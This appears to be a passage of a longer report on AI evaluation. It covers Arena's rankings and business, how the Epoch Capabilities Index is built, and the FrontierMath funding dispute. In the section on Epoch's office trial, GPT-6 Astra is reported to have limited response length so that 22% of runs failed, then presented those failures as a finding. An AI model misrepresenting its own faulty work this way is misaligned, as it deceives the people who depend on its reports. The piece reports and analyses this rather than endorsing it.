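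| Versions tested | Correlation between their scores | Lead needed, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1.64 |
| 27 | 0.86 | 2.31 |
| 27 | 0.56 | 2.68 |
| 27 | no assumption | 2.90 |

Yang and Chen applied the method mainly to the Open LLM Leaderboard, because Hugging Face had kept the answers to individual questions. They examined 394 cases in which a model led the next-ranked model from another developer. Only three leads passed the usual threshold of 1.64 standard errors, and the median lead was 0.17. Hidden testing hardly matters for the other 391, because the published data already could not separate the two models.

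The first-placed model led by 2.61 standard errors. With a correlation of 0.56 and an allowance for uncertainty in the other estimates, that lead would still count as evidence if the developer had tested up to eight versions, but not if it had tested 27, the number Meta tested on Arena. Yang and Chen have no evidence that this developer did anything similar.

Yang and Chen also tried the method on Arena, using 135,632 public battles between 52 models. On a fixed benchmark, two versions of a model answer the same questions, so their chance errors tend to be similar. On Arena, each version is judged by different users on different prompts, and Yang and Chen found almost no correlation between the errors of models from the same developer. Hidden testing therefore distorts Arena's scores more, relative to their standard errors, than it would distort scores on a fixed test.

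Most of the leads near the top were between 0.04 and 1.4 standard errors, below the ordinary threshold of 1.64. The leader's was 2.47, enough for a single version but below the 2.90 needed for the best of 27. One other lead, of 3.9, passed every test. Yang and Chen calculated their own ratings and did not reproduce Arena's current filters and corrections, so these results illustrate the method rather than assess today's ranking. Secrecy makes a lead harder to establish, because raising the threshold from 1.64 to 2.90 roughly triples the number of votes needed.

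### Agents and the Alignment Index

Voters can judge only what they notice, so a user may be pleased with an AI agent that reports a job as finished after skipping half the work. In June 2026 Arena launched an Agent Arena, which ranks agents partly by what happens during real sessions, including whether users download the resulting files, express disapproval or have to try again. The Alignment Index followed on 8 October and uses agent sessions to measure failures such as unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive claims that a task is complete.

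The public could learn things from these measures that a popularity ranking doesn't show. But the measures depend on rules for recognising a failure, and Arena is still changing some of those rules in Agent Arena. The original steerability score counted how often a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it, so a model had more chances to score if it made more mistakes and got no credit for being right the first time. Arena changed the calculation at the end of September.

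Two weeks later Arena replaced its score for recovering from command-line errors, which had the same fault, and had an AI judge decide what counted as an error. Many models changed position. Arena explained both changes and promised to publish recalculated scores for earlier data. Until it does, a trend across the autumn of 2026 would mix changes in the models with changes in how the scores were defined.

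### How researchers use the rankings

Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026), in *The Trust Paradox*, interviewed eight computer science researchers about leaderboards. All eight preferred rankings based on votes to those based on fixed tests. They liked that the prompts came from real users, and some found benchmark scores hard to interpret. One did not understand what a score of 68% or 72% on MMLU, the multiple-choice test, meant.

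None of the eight treated the rankings as authoritative. They used them as "weak priors", a way to narrow down the models worth trying, and then relied on colleagues' advice and their own tests. Seven said they chose models mainly through other people's recommendations. Five raised the possibility that someone could manipulate the votes, and four wanted to know who the voters were.

The unanimous preference is weaker evidence than it sounds. Five of the eight participants had known little or nothing about leaderboards beforehand, and the interviewers showed participants a visual comparison of the two kinds, so several were giving a first impression. Sadeghi and colleagues recruited the eight through one Canadian university's computer science department and personal contacts. A sample this small and narrow can't represent the profession, and they do not claim that it does.

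Seven participants said cost was missing, more than named any other feature, and Arena now includes it. In its November table, Arena recommends MiMo-V2.6-Pro for daily use at a tenth of the leader's price. The leader is 46 points ahead, so it would win about 57% of votes between the two. That comparison is probably more useful to someone choosing a model than knowing which one is first.

### From university project to company

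Arena had no revenue for its first two and a half years. According to *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra, the project became a company in April 2025, the month of the Maverick dispute. In May it raised $100 million at a $600 million valuation from investors including Andreessen Horowitz and UC Investments, and in September it launched its first paid product, AI Evaluations.

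A January 2026 funding round led by Felicis and UC Investments valued the company behind Arena at $1.7 billion, according to its law firm (Cooley, *LMArena Secures $150 Million Series A*, 2026). UC Investments manages the University of California's assets (SiliconANGLE, 2026), so the university system has a financial stake in a company that began on one of its campuses.

*Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that Arena's annualized revenue had reached $100 million, more than three times the December level. AI developers and other businesses buy detailed analyses of how models perform with Arena's users. They pay by use, not by fixed subscription, and Arena's chief executive acknowledged that the revenue was not recurring. Sacra notes that revenue depends on how many battles, votes and prompts customers need, and therefore on how actively developers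 are testing and releasing models.

The public leaderboard remains free to read. Arena also gives visitors free access to leading models. In return, visitors cast votes without pay, and Arena uses those votes for both the ranking and its paid product. Monthly visitors doubled to 10 million in the first half of 2026, according to Sacra.

Arena therefore earns money from companies whose products it ranks. Sacra's *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns* notes how close the commercial work is to the ranking, with more than 300 pre-release tests alongside public rankings of more than 400 models. It argues that even a sound scoring process will attract suspicion, which alone could drive away both voters and customers. Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model* argues that paid evaluations use the same anonymous votes and methods as the public ranking, and that favouring customers would destroy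 the credibility they pay for.

The defence is persuasive about crude favouritism, such as adding points to a customer's score. It is less persuasive about the advantages that Singh and colleagues described, which require no dishonest scoring. A developer that can pay for more battles can try more versions and learn more about what voters like, so its released model may deserve its higher rating under Arena's rules. A university lab with no evaluation budget would fall behind even if Arena treated every vote identically.

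The commercial incentive also affects disclosure, because customers may not want rivals to know how many versions they tested. Yang and Chen suggest that operators ask each developer for the number of candidates and a record of how it chose them before seeing any results, then publish how much hidden testing the lead could withstand. Arena already knows how many versions each developer has entered on its site, so it could publish that number without asking.

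## The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, places AI models on one scale of general ability. Epoch AI calculates it from results on several dozen benchmarks, without any votes, and its rankings can differ greatly from Arena's. Meta's specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Arena in April 2025. The public version has about the same ECI score as Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model almost a year older, in the table that accompanies Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

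The index exists mainly because no single benchmark can show a long trend. Most benchmarks saturate within a few years or even months. As Epoch AI explains, a test that is too hard is no more useful than a saturated one, because a bad model and an extremely bad one both score about 0%.

### Where the scores come from

The index draws on Epoch AI's Benchmarking Hub, a public database of test results. Epoch AI first ran two tests itself, GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5. It then added FrontierMath, SWE-bench Verified and a mock version of AIME, an American school mathematics competition. It runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond and the mock AIME, and eight times on MATH Level 5, which averages out much of the luck in a single attempt. It imports results for tests that would cost too much to run.

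Epoch AI's *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025) describes an overhaul of the database three months after it opened in November 2024. Readers can now open the logs of most of Epoch's own runs after passing a CAPTCHA, which makes odd results easier to investigate. For example, Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% on GPQA Diamond, below the 25% expected from guessing, because it often failed to give its answer in the required form. Epoch AI publishes no logs for MATH Level 5 while copyright discussions continue, and its FrontierMath logs show only ten public questions.

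Epoch often adds a new model's results to the database on the day the model comes out. Its index score can take longer, because a score requires results on at least four benchmarks.

The imported results are less uniform. Different evaluators use different harnesses, and for older benchmarks Epoch AI relied on scores that developers reported for their own models. Epoch acknowledges that developers may have reported only their better scores. Epoch and independent leaderboards reduce this bias by publishing the results of their own runs, whether good or bad. Epoch also sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them to benchmarks more aggressively, which would make the gap between open and closed models look smaller than it is.

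Some benchmarks are also faulty, as SWE-bench Verified was. Epoch now reviews benchmarks, and Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported the results of one batch in *The Epoch Brief* in October. The reviewers graded one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and lacked the information to judge another four.

### From scores to abilities

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the index. Google DeepMind paid for the research, and two of the five authors work there. They give each model an ability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The expected score is then:

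expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. As ability rises above that point, the score climbs towards 100% along an S-shaped curve, at a rate set by the slope. Arena's formula has the same shape, with an opposing model in place of the benchmark.

The approach resembles item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of tests at the same time. Exam boards usually apply it to individual questions. Ho and colleagues treat a whole benchmark as one question, because many benchmarks come with only an average score. Splitting a benchmark into two halves would therefore double its influence on the index without adding any evidence.

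An invented example shows how the method compares models that never took the same test. Suppose two tests each have a slope of 1, and the easier one has a difficulty of 0.

| Model (invented) | Easy test | Hard test | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | not taken | 0 |
| B | 82% | 38% | 1.5 |
| C | not taken | 62% | 2.5 |

Model A scored 50% on the easy test, so its ability equals the test's difficulty, 0. Rearranging the formula shows that ability minus difficulty equals ln(score / (1 − score)) divided by the slope. Model B scored 82% on the easy test, which puts its ability at 1.5. B scored 38% on the hard test, so its ability is 0.5 below that test's difficulty, and the difficulty is 2. Model C scored 62% on the hard test, which puts its ability 0.5 above the difficulty, at 2.5.

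A plain average would have made B and C look almost equal, because B's two scores average 60% and C's only score is 62%. The method also predicts that C would score 92% on the easy test and A would score 12% on the hard one, and someone could check both predictions by running those tests.

Only B took both tests, and one model's scores are not enough to determine the hard test's slope. If the slope were 2 instead of 1, the estimate of C's ability would be about 2.0 instead of 2.5. With real data, the method needs many models that have taken several of the same tests. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They excluded models with results on three benchmarks or fewer, then used a computer to adjust all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores were as close as possible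 to the real ones.

The estimates are least reliable for the newest and hardest tests. When almost every model scores near zero, the data come from the flat bottom of the curve, where a very hard test looks much like an extremely hard one. Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of these tests.

### What the numbers on the scale mean

As with Arena's ratings, only the differences between numbers on the scale matter. Even the size of those differences is arbitrary, because doubling every ability and difficulty and halving every slope would leave the predicted scores unchanged, so someone has to choose a zero and a unit, as with temperature. The paper gives WinoGrande, an old common-sense test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which puts GPT-5 at 2.65. For the public index, Epoch AI stretched and shifted the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores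 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 on the paper's scale, 0.84 below GPT-5. That gap is 20 points on the index, so one unit on the paper's scale equals about 24 index points. Percentage differences between index scores are meaningless, so a model at 165 is 15 points above GPT-5 but not 10% more capable.

### How well the method predicts

Ho and colleagues first compared the scores their curves predicted with the actual scores. On benchmarks with more than 25 results, the curves accounted for 71% of the variation on average, and on those with more than 40, they accounted for 81%. This is a fairly easy test, because they had fitted the curves to those same scores.

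A stricter test used METR's time horizons, which estimate how long a task a model can complete. Ho and colleagues fitted the relationship between ability and time horizon on about 60% of the models with both measures, then predicted the time horizons of the rest. The index method accounted for 85% of the variation (on a logarithmic scale), compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. FrontierMath reached 97%, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon, and a high figure is much more likely to occur by chance with so few models.

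The largest errors follow a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests understanding of images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI analysed nearly the same data and found a second dimension beside general ability, which he called "Claudiness". Models that score high on it are good at coding but poor at vision and mathematics. One number predicts most scores fairly well, but it can mislead someone choosing a model for a particular job.

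To make a forecast, Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line to the abilities of only those models that set a new record when they came out. The record rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Extended to October 2028, the line reaches about 4.4 units, or roughly 190 points on the index.

Ho and colleagues also tried forecasting from September 2024, using only the data available then. The line was slightly too low over the following year, probably because companies began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They chose that date as a hard case, but the error is still a useful warning, because a straight line contains no information about what causes progress and can't be used to predict the effect of a new technique.

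The scale can also be used to estimate how fast training methods are improving. Ho and colleagues measured how much ability rises with computing power within three families of Llama models, each trained with one recipe, and attributed the remaining improvement at the frontier to better methods. They conclude that the computing power needed to reach a given ability falls about sixfold each year. This estimate depends heavily on which family is used to convert ability gains into computing power. Llama 2 gives a factor of 4 and Llama 3.1 a factor of 20, and the range widens to between 1 and 50 when statistical error is included. A forecaster could use the direction of this result but could not rely much on the number.

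### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Progress might accelerate sharply if AI systems began to automate AI research. Ho and colleagues tested whether the index would show this by generating artificial data in which abilities suddenly started to rise twice as fast. When the data had moderate noise and all models sped up, their method detected the change within two to three months.

The method also raised false alarms, reporting an acceleration 38% of the time on average when the artificial data contained none. If a real acceleration were under way in one in ten tests, fewer than one alarm in four would be genuine, even if the method caught every real case. Ho and colleagues recommend the method only as a prompt for further investigation.

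On real data, the method placed a change in April 2024, when growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. That 1.95-fold increase was just below the preset alarm threshold of 2.

Epoch AI later repeated the exercise on the index itself, using 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, 17 of which had set a record. It tried 5,000 dates for a possible change in the trend's slope and chose the best-fitting one, 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards.

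To see how much the result depended on particular models, Epoch randomly resampled the data many times and refitted the lines. The 90% range for growth was 6 to 11 points a year before the bend and 13 to 18 after it. Those ranges do not overlap, so growth on this scale probably sped up. The size of the speed-up is much less certain, with a 90% range of 1.3 to 3.1 times.

The timing of the acceleration is uncertain too, with a range from March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch notes that it roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, but OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, on 12 September 2024, after that range. Reasoning models probably helped keep growth fast, but they are a poor explanation for a change that began before their release.

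Epoch compared the bent line only with a straight one and left testing a smooth exponential curve for later. A bent line would also fit the data better than a straight one if growth had sped up gradually, so the analysis does not establish that anything sudden happened in April 2024.

An outsider can repeat all of this because Epoch publishes the data and Ho and colleagues published their code. Epoch has already corrected its published analysis once after outside feedback. It had joined the two lines in a way that made the second fit slightly worse than necessary. Fixing this moved the estimated date by one day.

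### The scores in late 2026, and two changes of method

The latest published record is 174, held by Claude Fable 5.2 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*, 11 November). As a rough comparison, the previous year's straight-line forecast, which reaches 4.4 units in October 2028, implies about 3.35 units for November 2026, or 167 points. The actual record was 7 points higher, which is almost half a year ahead at the post-2024 pace. A forecast from the same starting point that used the faster growth found after April 2024 would have given about 170, so the acceleration was worth including, whatever caused it.

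Part of the 7-point gap may come from changes to the index. AIgazine's *Epoch AI updates capability index with stronger benchmarking method* reports that in March 2026 Epoch stopped giving separate scores to different configurations of a model, such as its reasoning modes. Epoch now gives each model one score, using its strongest result across all settings.

Showing only each model's best-scoring setting makes the chart easier to read and is suitable for comparing what models can do at their best. But it introduces the same upward bias as picking the best of several versions on Arena. If a model had four equally good settings, the highest score would on average be about one standard error too high. The best setting may also be slower and more expensive than the one most people use.

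The second change concerns uncertainty. In the December 2025 table, Gemini 3 Pro had 154.0 points with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, and GPT-5.2 had 152.0 with an interval from 149.0 to 157.0. The overlap alone doesn't determine how likely it is that Gemini 3 Pro is better, because errors in the shared benchmarks affect both scores. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a replacement method that allows direct comparisons between models. A Bayesian model starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown quantity and narrows it as data come in. It estimates the plausible abilities of all the models together, so Epoch can calculate the chance that one is ahead of another.

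Scores can also change without a change of method, because every new result enters the same joint calculation and can shift the estimates for models that nobody has retested. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* listed GPT-6 Astra at 166 points and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. By 23 October, Mantell and Stewart had Fable 5.1 at 166, tied with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and behind GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The rise may reflect new test results for Fable 5.1 or a shift in the whole scale. Anyone recording a forecast should save a dated copy of the table, because two points separated first place from second in Lee's figures.

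Lee also broke the scores down by subject. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index but scored 164 on the software engineering version, behind Fable 5.1's 167. A general index with more coding tests could have put Fable 5.1 first.

The same method can work on private data. According to the online guide *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic used it in its safety evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, combining internal benchmarks with external ones. A company can track its unreleased models this way, but outsiders can't recalculate a score that depends on private tests.

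### When a composite score falls

Artificial Analysis publishes another composite, the Intelligence Index. *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1*, a September 2026 comparison by the software vendor Improvado, reported that the two models tied at 53 on this index, while Epoch's index favoured Astra. The two indexes use different scales, so Astra's 53 on the Intelligence Index does not conflict with its 166 on Epoch's.

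A reader who remembered a higher top score from earlier in the year would first need to check whether the index's version had changed before concluding that AI had got worse or that progress had stalled. If an index averages ten tests and the operator replaces one on which the best model scores 90% with one on which it scores 30%, the model's average falls by 6 points although the model hasn't changed. A replacement can also raise scores, as it did in the firm's Coding Agent Index that June.

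Epoch's method estimates how hard each test is, so a model that scores 30% on a hard test is not penalized if other models of similar ability score just as low. The two anchor models also keep their scores of 130 and 150 when the set of tests changes, but the 20 points between them may then represent a different mix of skills.

### Whether the points are equal

Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about may not increase in step with the index. Benchmark results alone cannot show that equal rises are equally impressive, because a differently spaced scale can fit the same results just as well.

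To see why, write the formula in terms of odds, the expected score divided by the expected shortfall from 100%:

odds = e^(α(C − D)) = (K / L)^α, where K = e^C and L = e^D

K would measure ability just as well as C and give the same predicted scores, but the distances between models would change. On the paper's scale, C, the step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 is four times as large as the step from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Measured in K, it is seven times as large. The steady rise of 0.55 units a year in C becomes exponential growth of 73% a year in K.

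The data don't show whether progress is steady or explosive, though a reader may conclude that it is steady from the straight line or explosive from the curve. Epoch compares its index with IQ, which has the same weakness. No experiment has shown that the 15 points between an IQ of 115 and one of 130 are the same amount of intelligence as the 15 points between 85 and 100.

People want to know how well a model can write software or do research, but even on an ideal scale of test performance, scores could relate to that ability in almost any way. Gaining the last few points on a coding benchmark might make little practical difference, or it might finally allow a company to stop checking the model's work.

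This objection does not affect several uses of the index. The order of the models is the same on either scale, and so are the scores that the method predicts for a test a model has not taken. A forecaster can also extend a trend line that has held for years without believing that the scale's units are equal. The past regularity is a reason to choose a scale on which the trend is straight, but it does not guarantee that the trend will continue.

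The claim that progress nearly doubled in speed is less certain. Growth in K also speeds up, from about 42% to 99% a year on the paper's figures, but a scale that compressed the upper end would shrink or remove the acceleration. The choice of tests also matters. Ho and colleagues say that their benchmarks are probably biased towards mathematics and reasoning. If more tests of that kind were added just as companies were training models to reason, the index would rise faster partly because it had begun to measure what the new models did best. METR's measure also accelerated in 2024, which is some evidence of a real change, but weaker evidence than two independent measurements would give, since both rely on tests that people wrote to challenge the models of the time.

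### The leading models at work in Epoch's office

In October 2026, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the results against the standards they would apply to an employee. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

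Hong and colleagues say they would have rejected every task or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it. A 65% score did not mean that a model had done two thirds of the job, because the requirements it met may have been the easy ones. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited response length so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart when asked for one in Epoch's style. The models did better at well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, which is also the kind of work that benchmarks can grade most easily.

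A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on a round with newer models. None of the six met the employee standard, including the two at the top of the index.

These results do not contradict the index, because it compares models with one another and no point on its scale marks the level at which an employer could stop checking a model's work. But a newspaper reader could easily take a record of 174 to mean that models were near that level or already past it. The trial helps correct that impression, though it covers a few tasks at one research group, whose own staff set the standard.

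Its average is also a poor basis for a trend. Hong and colleagues removed the task of making a basic chart because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If they keep removing tasks that models have mastered, the average could stay near 65% for years even as AI takes over more of the office's work.

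## FrontierMath, a benchmark paid for by a company it ranks

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred original mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians, and its scores feed into the combined index. OpenAI paid for the work, owns the core problems and can read most of the solutions. OpenAI's models have also set several records on the benchmark. Epoch AI did not publicly name its funder until December 2024, when OpenAI announced a score more than twelve times the previous best.

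Each problem has a definite answer, often a whole number or a formula, that a computer can check. The model can reason at length and run Python code before it submits a short program that returns its answer. It gets one point or zero for each problem. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours, and the hardest take days. Epoch has published twelve problems as examples and has not made the rest public.

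The original 300 problems form three tiers, from hard undergraduate questions to ones that a doctoral student might explore. In July 2025 Epoch added Tier 4, which has 50 research-level problems written mostly by professors and postdoctoral researchers.

FrontierMath grades only the final answer, so a model can solve a problem in ways its author did not intend. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that Jay Pantone of Marquette University judged two AI solutions to his problems valid but noted that both relied on numerical shortcuts. GPT-5.4 Pro apparently solved another problem by finding a 2011 preprint that the problem's author had never seen. Finding such a paper is a useful research skill, but it differs from working out the result.

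### How the funding came out

When Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024, the leading models scored under 2%. Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that its contract with OpenAI barred Epoch from naming the company publicly without permission. Epoch asked for permission before the November announcement but received it only before 20 December, when OpenAI presented its o3 model. The Decoder gives o3's announced score as 25.2%, against a previous best of 2.0%.

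Epoch then updated its paper to disclose the funding, but it did not explain until January that OpenAI owned the 300 problems and had access to most of the solutions.

Many of the more than 60 mathematicians who contributed still did not know that OpenAI was involved. An Epoch contractor complained about this in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. According to the post, contributors had promised to keep their problems confidential, and most of them assumed that Epoch would do the same and that only Epoch would run the test.

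Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and explained that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding earlier (Fortune, 2025). According to Epoch's fuller statement, the contract restricted public announcements but allowed Epoch to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, which weakens that excuse. Epoch accepted that it should have been more systematic and open with contributors.

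Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. OpenAI said it had not used them to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all. This broader assurance matters because a company can benefit from a test without training on it, for example by using the scores to choose which model version to release. Outsiders could not check either statement.

### The held-out set

Epoch's remedy was to withhold the solutions to about 50 of the original problems from OpenAI. OpenAI would still own these problems and see the questions, but Epoch could compare a model's results on them with its results on problems whose solutions OpenAI had. The set was unfinished in January 2025, so it could not be used to check the score OpenAI had announced the month before. It also gives less protection than a fully secret set, since a company with the questions could pay mathematicians to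 answer them. For Tier 4, Epoch withheld both the questions and the solutions for 20 problems.

Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* includes such a comparison for GPT-5.4 Pro:

| Problems | Solutions available to OpenAI | Solutions held out |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

If OpenAI had trained the model on the solutions, the model should have done better on the problems in the middle column. It did better on Tiers 1–3 but much worse on Tier 4, and neither difference is statistically significant. The standard error for Tiers 1–3 is about 7.5 points, so this comparison would usually miss a real advantage of 10 points. The results are still good evidence that the model didn't depend on memorised solutions, because a model that did could hardly have solved 11 of 20 problems that OpenAI had never received.

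### Two scores for o3

Epoch tested o3 after its public release in April 2025 and got about 10%, as BusinessGhana reported. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a better harness or more computing power. OpenAI had also used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. The model OpenAI released in April may also have differed from the one it tested in December.

The change in problems probably can't explain the whole gap. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems is about 45 solutions, and 10% of 290 is 29. Suppose the larger set kept the earlier problems, apart from any of the ten that Epoch had made public. Even if all 29 solutions were to earlier problems and the released model could also have solved all ten public ones, it would have solved at most 39 of the original 180.

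Computing power is a more likely explanation for the gap. OpenAI's December results included a lower figure that matched Epoch's. Epoch's test was also fairly restrictive. In November 2025, Epoch raised the limit on how much text a model could process per problem tenfold, to a million tokens (short fragments of text), because models kept running out. This implies that the limit was about 100,000 tokens when it tested o3.

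A similar gap had appeared with o3-mini, a smaller model. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* compares OpenAI's figure of 32% with Epoch's 11%. OpenAI reported that o3-mini did almost as well on the hardest of the three tiers, at 28%. Epoch tested it at a lower setting and found that it did much better on the easiest tier than on the other two. Extra computing might help most with hard problems, but having seen the solutions would have the same effect, and Epoch acknowledged that it lacked full insight into OpenAI's methods.

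OpenAI's 25% figure was a poor guide to how the released model would perform under Epoch's conditions, though this doesn't show that OpenAI cheated. A chart that added OpenAI's figure to Epoch's results would have appeared to show mathematical ability rising sharply in December and falling sharply in April.

### Errors in 42% of the problems

In June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath after correcting 135 problems and removing 12. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that 42% of the problems had contained errors. Tier 4 shrank from 50 problems to 43.

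According to the Chinese technology writer henry (2026), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI found more errors in FrontierMath than expected during its own testing. Epoch then used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to look for suspicious problems and had mathematicians check them. Epoch lists the audit among its 2026 projects for OpenAI.

OpenAI's access therefore helped to improve the test. But a developer is most likely to notice an error in the answer key when its own model is wrongly marked down, and has less reason to check when its model gives the same wrong answer as the key. When Epoch corrected two Tier 4 problems in January 2026, the only models it credited with right answers to them were OpenAI's. That may be because OpenAI had the strongest mathematical models at the time. A review of the whole benchmark is fairer because it does not depend on which company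 complains.

The errors affected 128 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3. If each one had caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 57%. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that models of the day could solve less than 70% of FrontierMath. It had noticed that repeated attempts stopped producing new solutions, and that 32 runs of GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other run had. Errors in the answer key may explain part of that apparent limit.

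### A near-perfect score in 14 months

The best model scored about 5% when Tier 4 opened in July 2025, and Epoch suggested that AI might not solve some problems for decades. By January 2026, AI models had together solved 17 of the 48 private problems. GPT-5.4 Pro later scored 38% on its own. In September, henry reported that GPT-6 Astra had solved the last problem and that Epoch now considered the tier saturated. That problem was one of Pantone's, and this time he found the AI's method close to his own.

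OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4, compared with 87.8% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 83.0% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores are not comparable with GPT-5.4 Pro's 38%, which came from the version with the errors. A chart that combined the two versions would probably exaggerate the improvement, though a correction of this size could not account for the whole rise to nearly 100%.

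It is less clear who ran the test. OpenAI says in a general note that evaluations of its GPT models ran in its research environment or through its API, the service that lets other software use a model, which suggests OpenAI did the testing. But the revised tier has 41 private problems, and 40 out of 41 is 97.6%. Epoch also says OpenAI has access to only part of the benchmark, so Epoch may have run at least the held-out problems. OpenAI reported the best score at any effort setting, so luck may have raised it, but one problem more or less would not change the conclusion that the test is saturated.

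### Problems that nobody has solved

Epoch next launched FrontierMath: Open Problems, in July 2026, a set of unsolved problems that mathematicians have seriously tried to solve. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes how a computer can check a solution that no human has found. Many of the problems ask for a mathematical object with certain properties, which can be extremely hard to find but easy to test. This format favours combinatorics and number theory, and excludes most questions that need a written proof.

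Epoch does not give models a percentage score on this benchmark. It removes each problem once someone solves it, and it estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution that a computer could verify. Forecasters therefore get a list of dated solutions instead of a curve. The first solution came from GPT-5.4 Pro, on a problem in the lowest of four categories of importance. Epoch then found that models from Google and Anthropic could sometimes solve it too, according to its article *First AI solution on FrontierMath*.

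A second benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, does produce a score. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 important unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős. The model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, for at most $300 in computing costs. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and that four other models solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five, for a total of more than $220,000.

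The four scores of zero do not separate the weaker models, but the top scores still have room to rise. Epoch has also published the code and the cost of each success, details that company announcements usually leave out. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given a model. About 63% of the 372 were full solutions, or roughly 6% of all the problems attempted. Only ten results came with the prompts. The 6% figure is useful to a forecaster mainly because OpenAI disclosed the number of attempts, though it depends on how OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems.

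Sponsors can't see solutions to Open Problems early because none exist in advance. Epoch is the sole owner and sells anyone access to the programs that check solutions, but by July 2026 only OpenAI had bought it. A buyer can check as many candidate solutions as it likes, which may help it solve a problem first, but the solution would still be a real discovery.

### Where Epoch AI's money comes from

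Epoch is a non-profit with 21 full-time staff at the last count. It raised $10.3 million in 2025 and spent $5 million, according to its impact report for that year (Epoch AI, 2026). Its largest donor by far is the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. The grants listed in Epoch AI's *Funders* add up to about $47.8 million since June 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. One grant of $70,000 was for improving FrontierMath and came two months after the dispute over OpenAI's role.

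Epoch also does commissioned work for AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and for governments and investors. It names these clients but doesn't disclose what they paid. The donations it lists for 2025 total about $9.96 million, so if both pages count income the same way, commissions were only a small part of that year's income. Epoch could probably survive losing any one corporate client, but losing Coefficient Giving would be much harder.

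Epoch also invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares. It discloses this and says the gains would give it more resources if AI became more important. The shares also give it a modest financial interest in the industry whose progress it measures.

### Disclosure, publication and control of the data

Google DeepMind commissioned the paper behind the combined index, which ranks Google's models, and the paper's author list showed the connection. FrontierMath's contributors had no similar sign that OpenAI was funding the benchmark. Epoch has since promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part. Our World in Data, which republishes the scores, now notes that OpenAI funded the benchmark and that OpenAI's models are among those tested.

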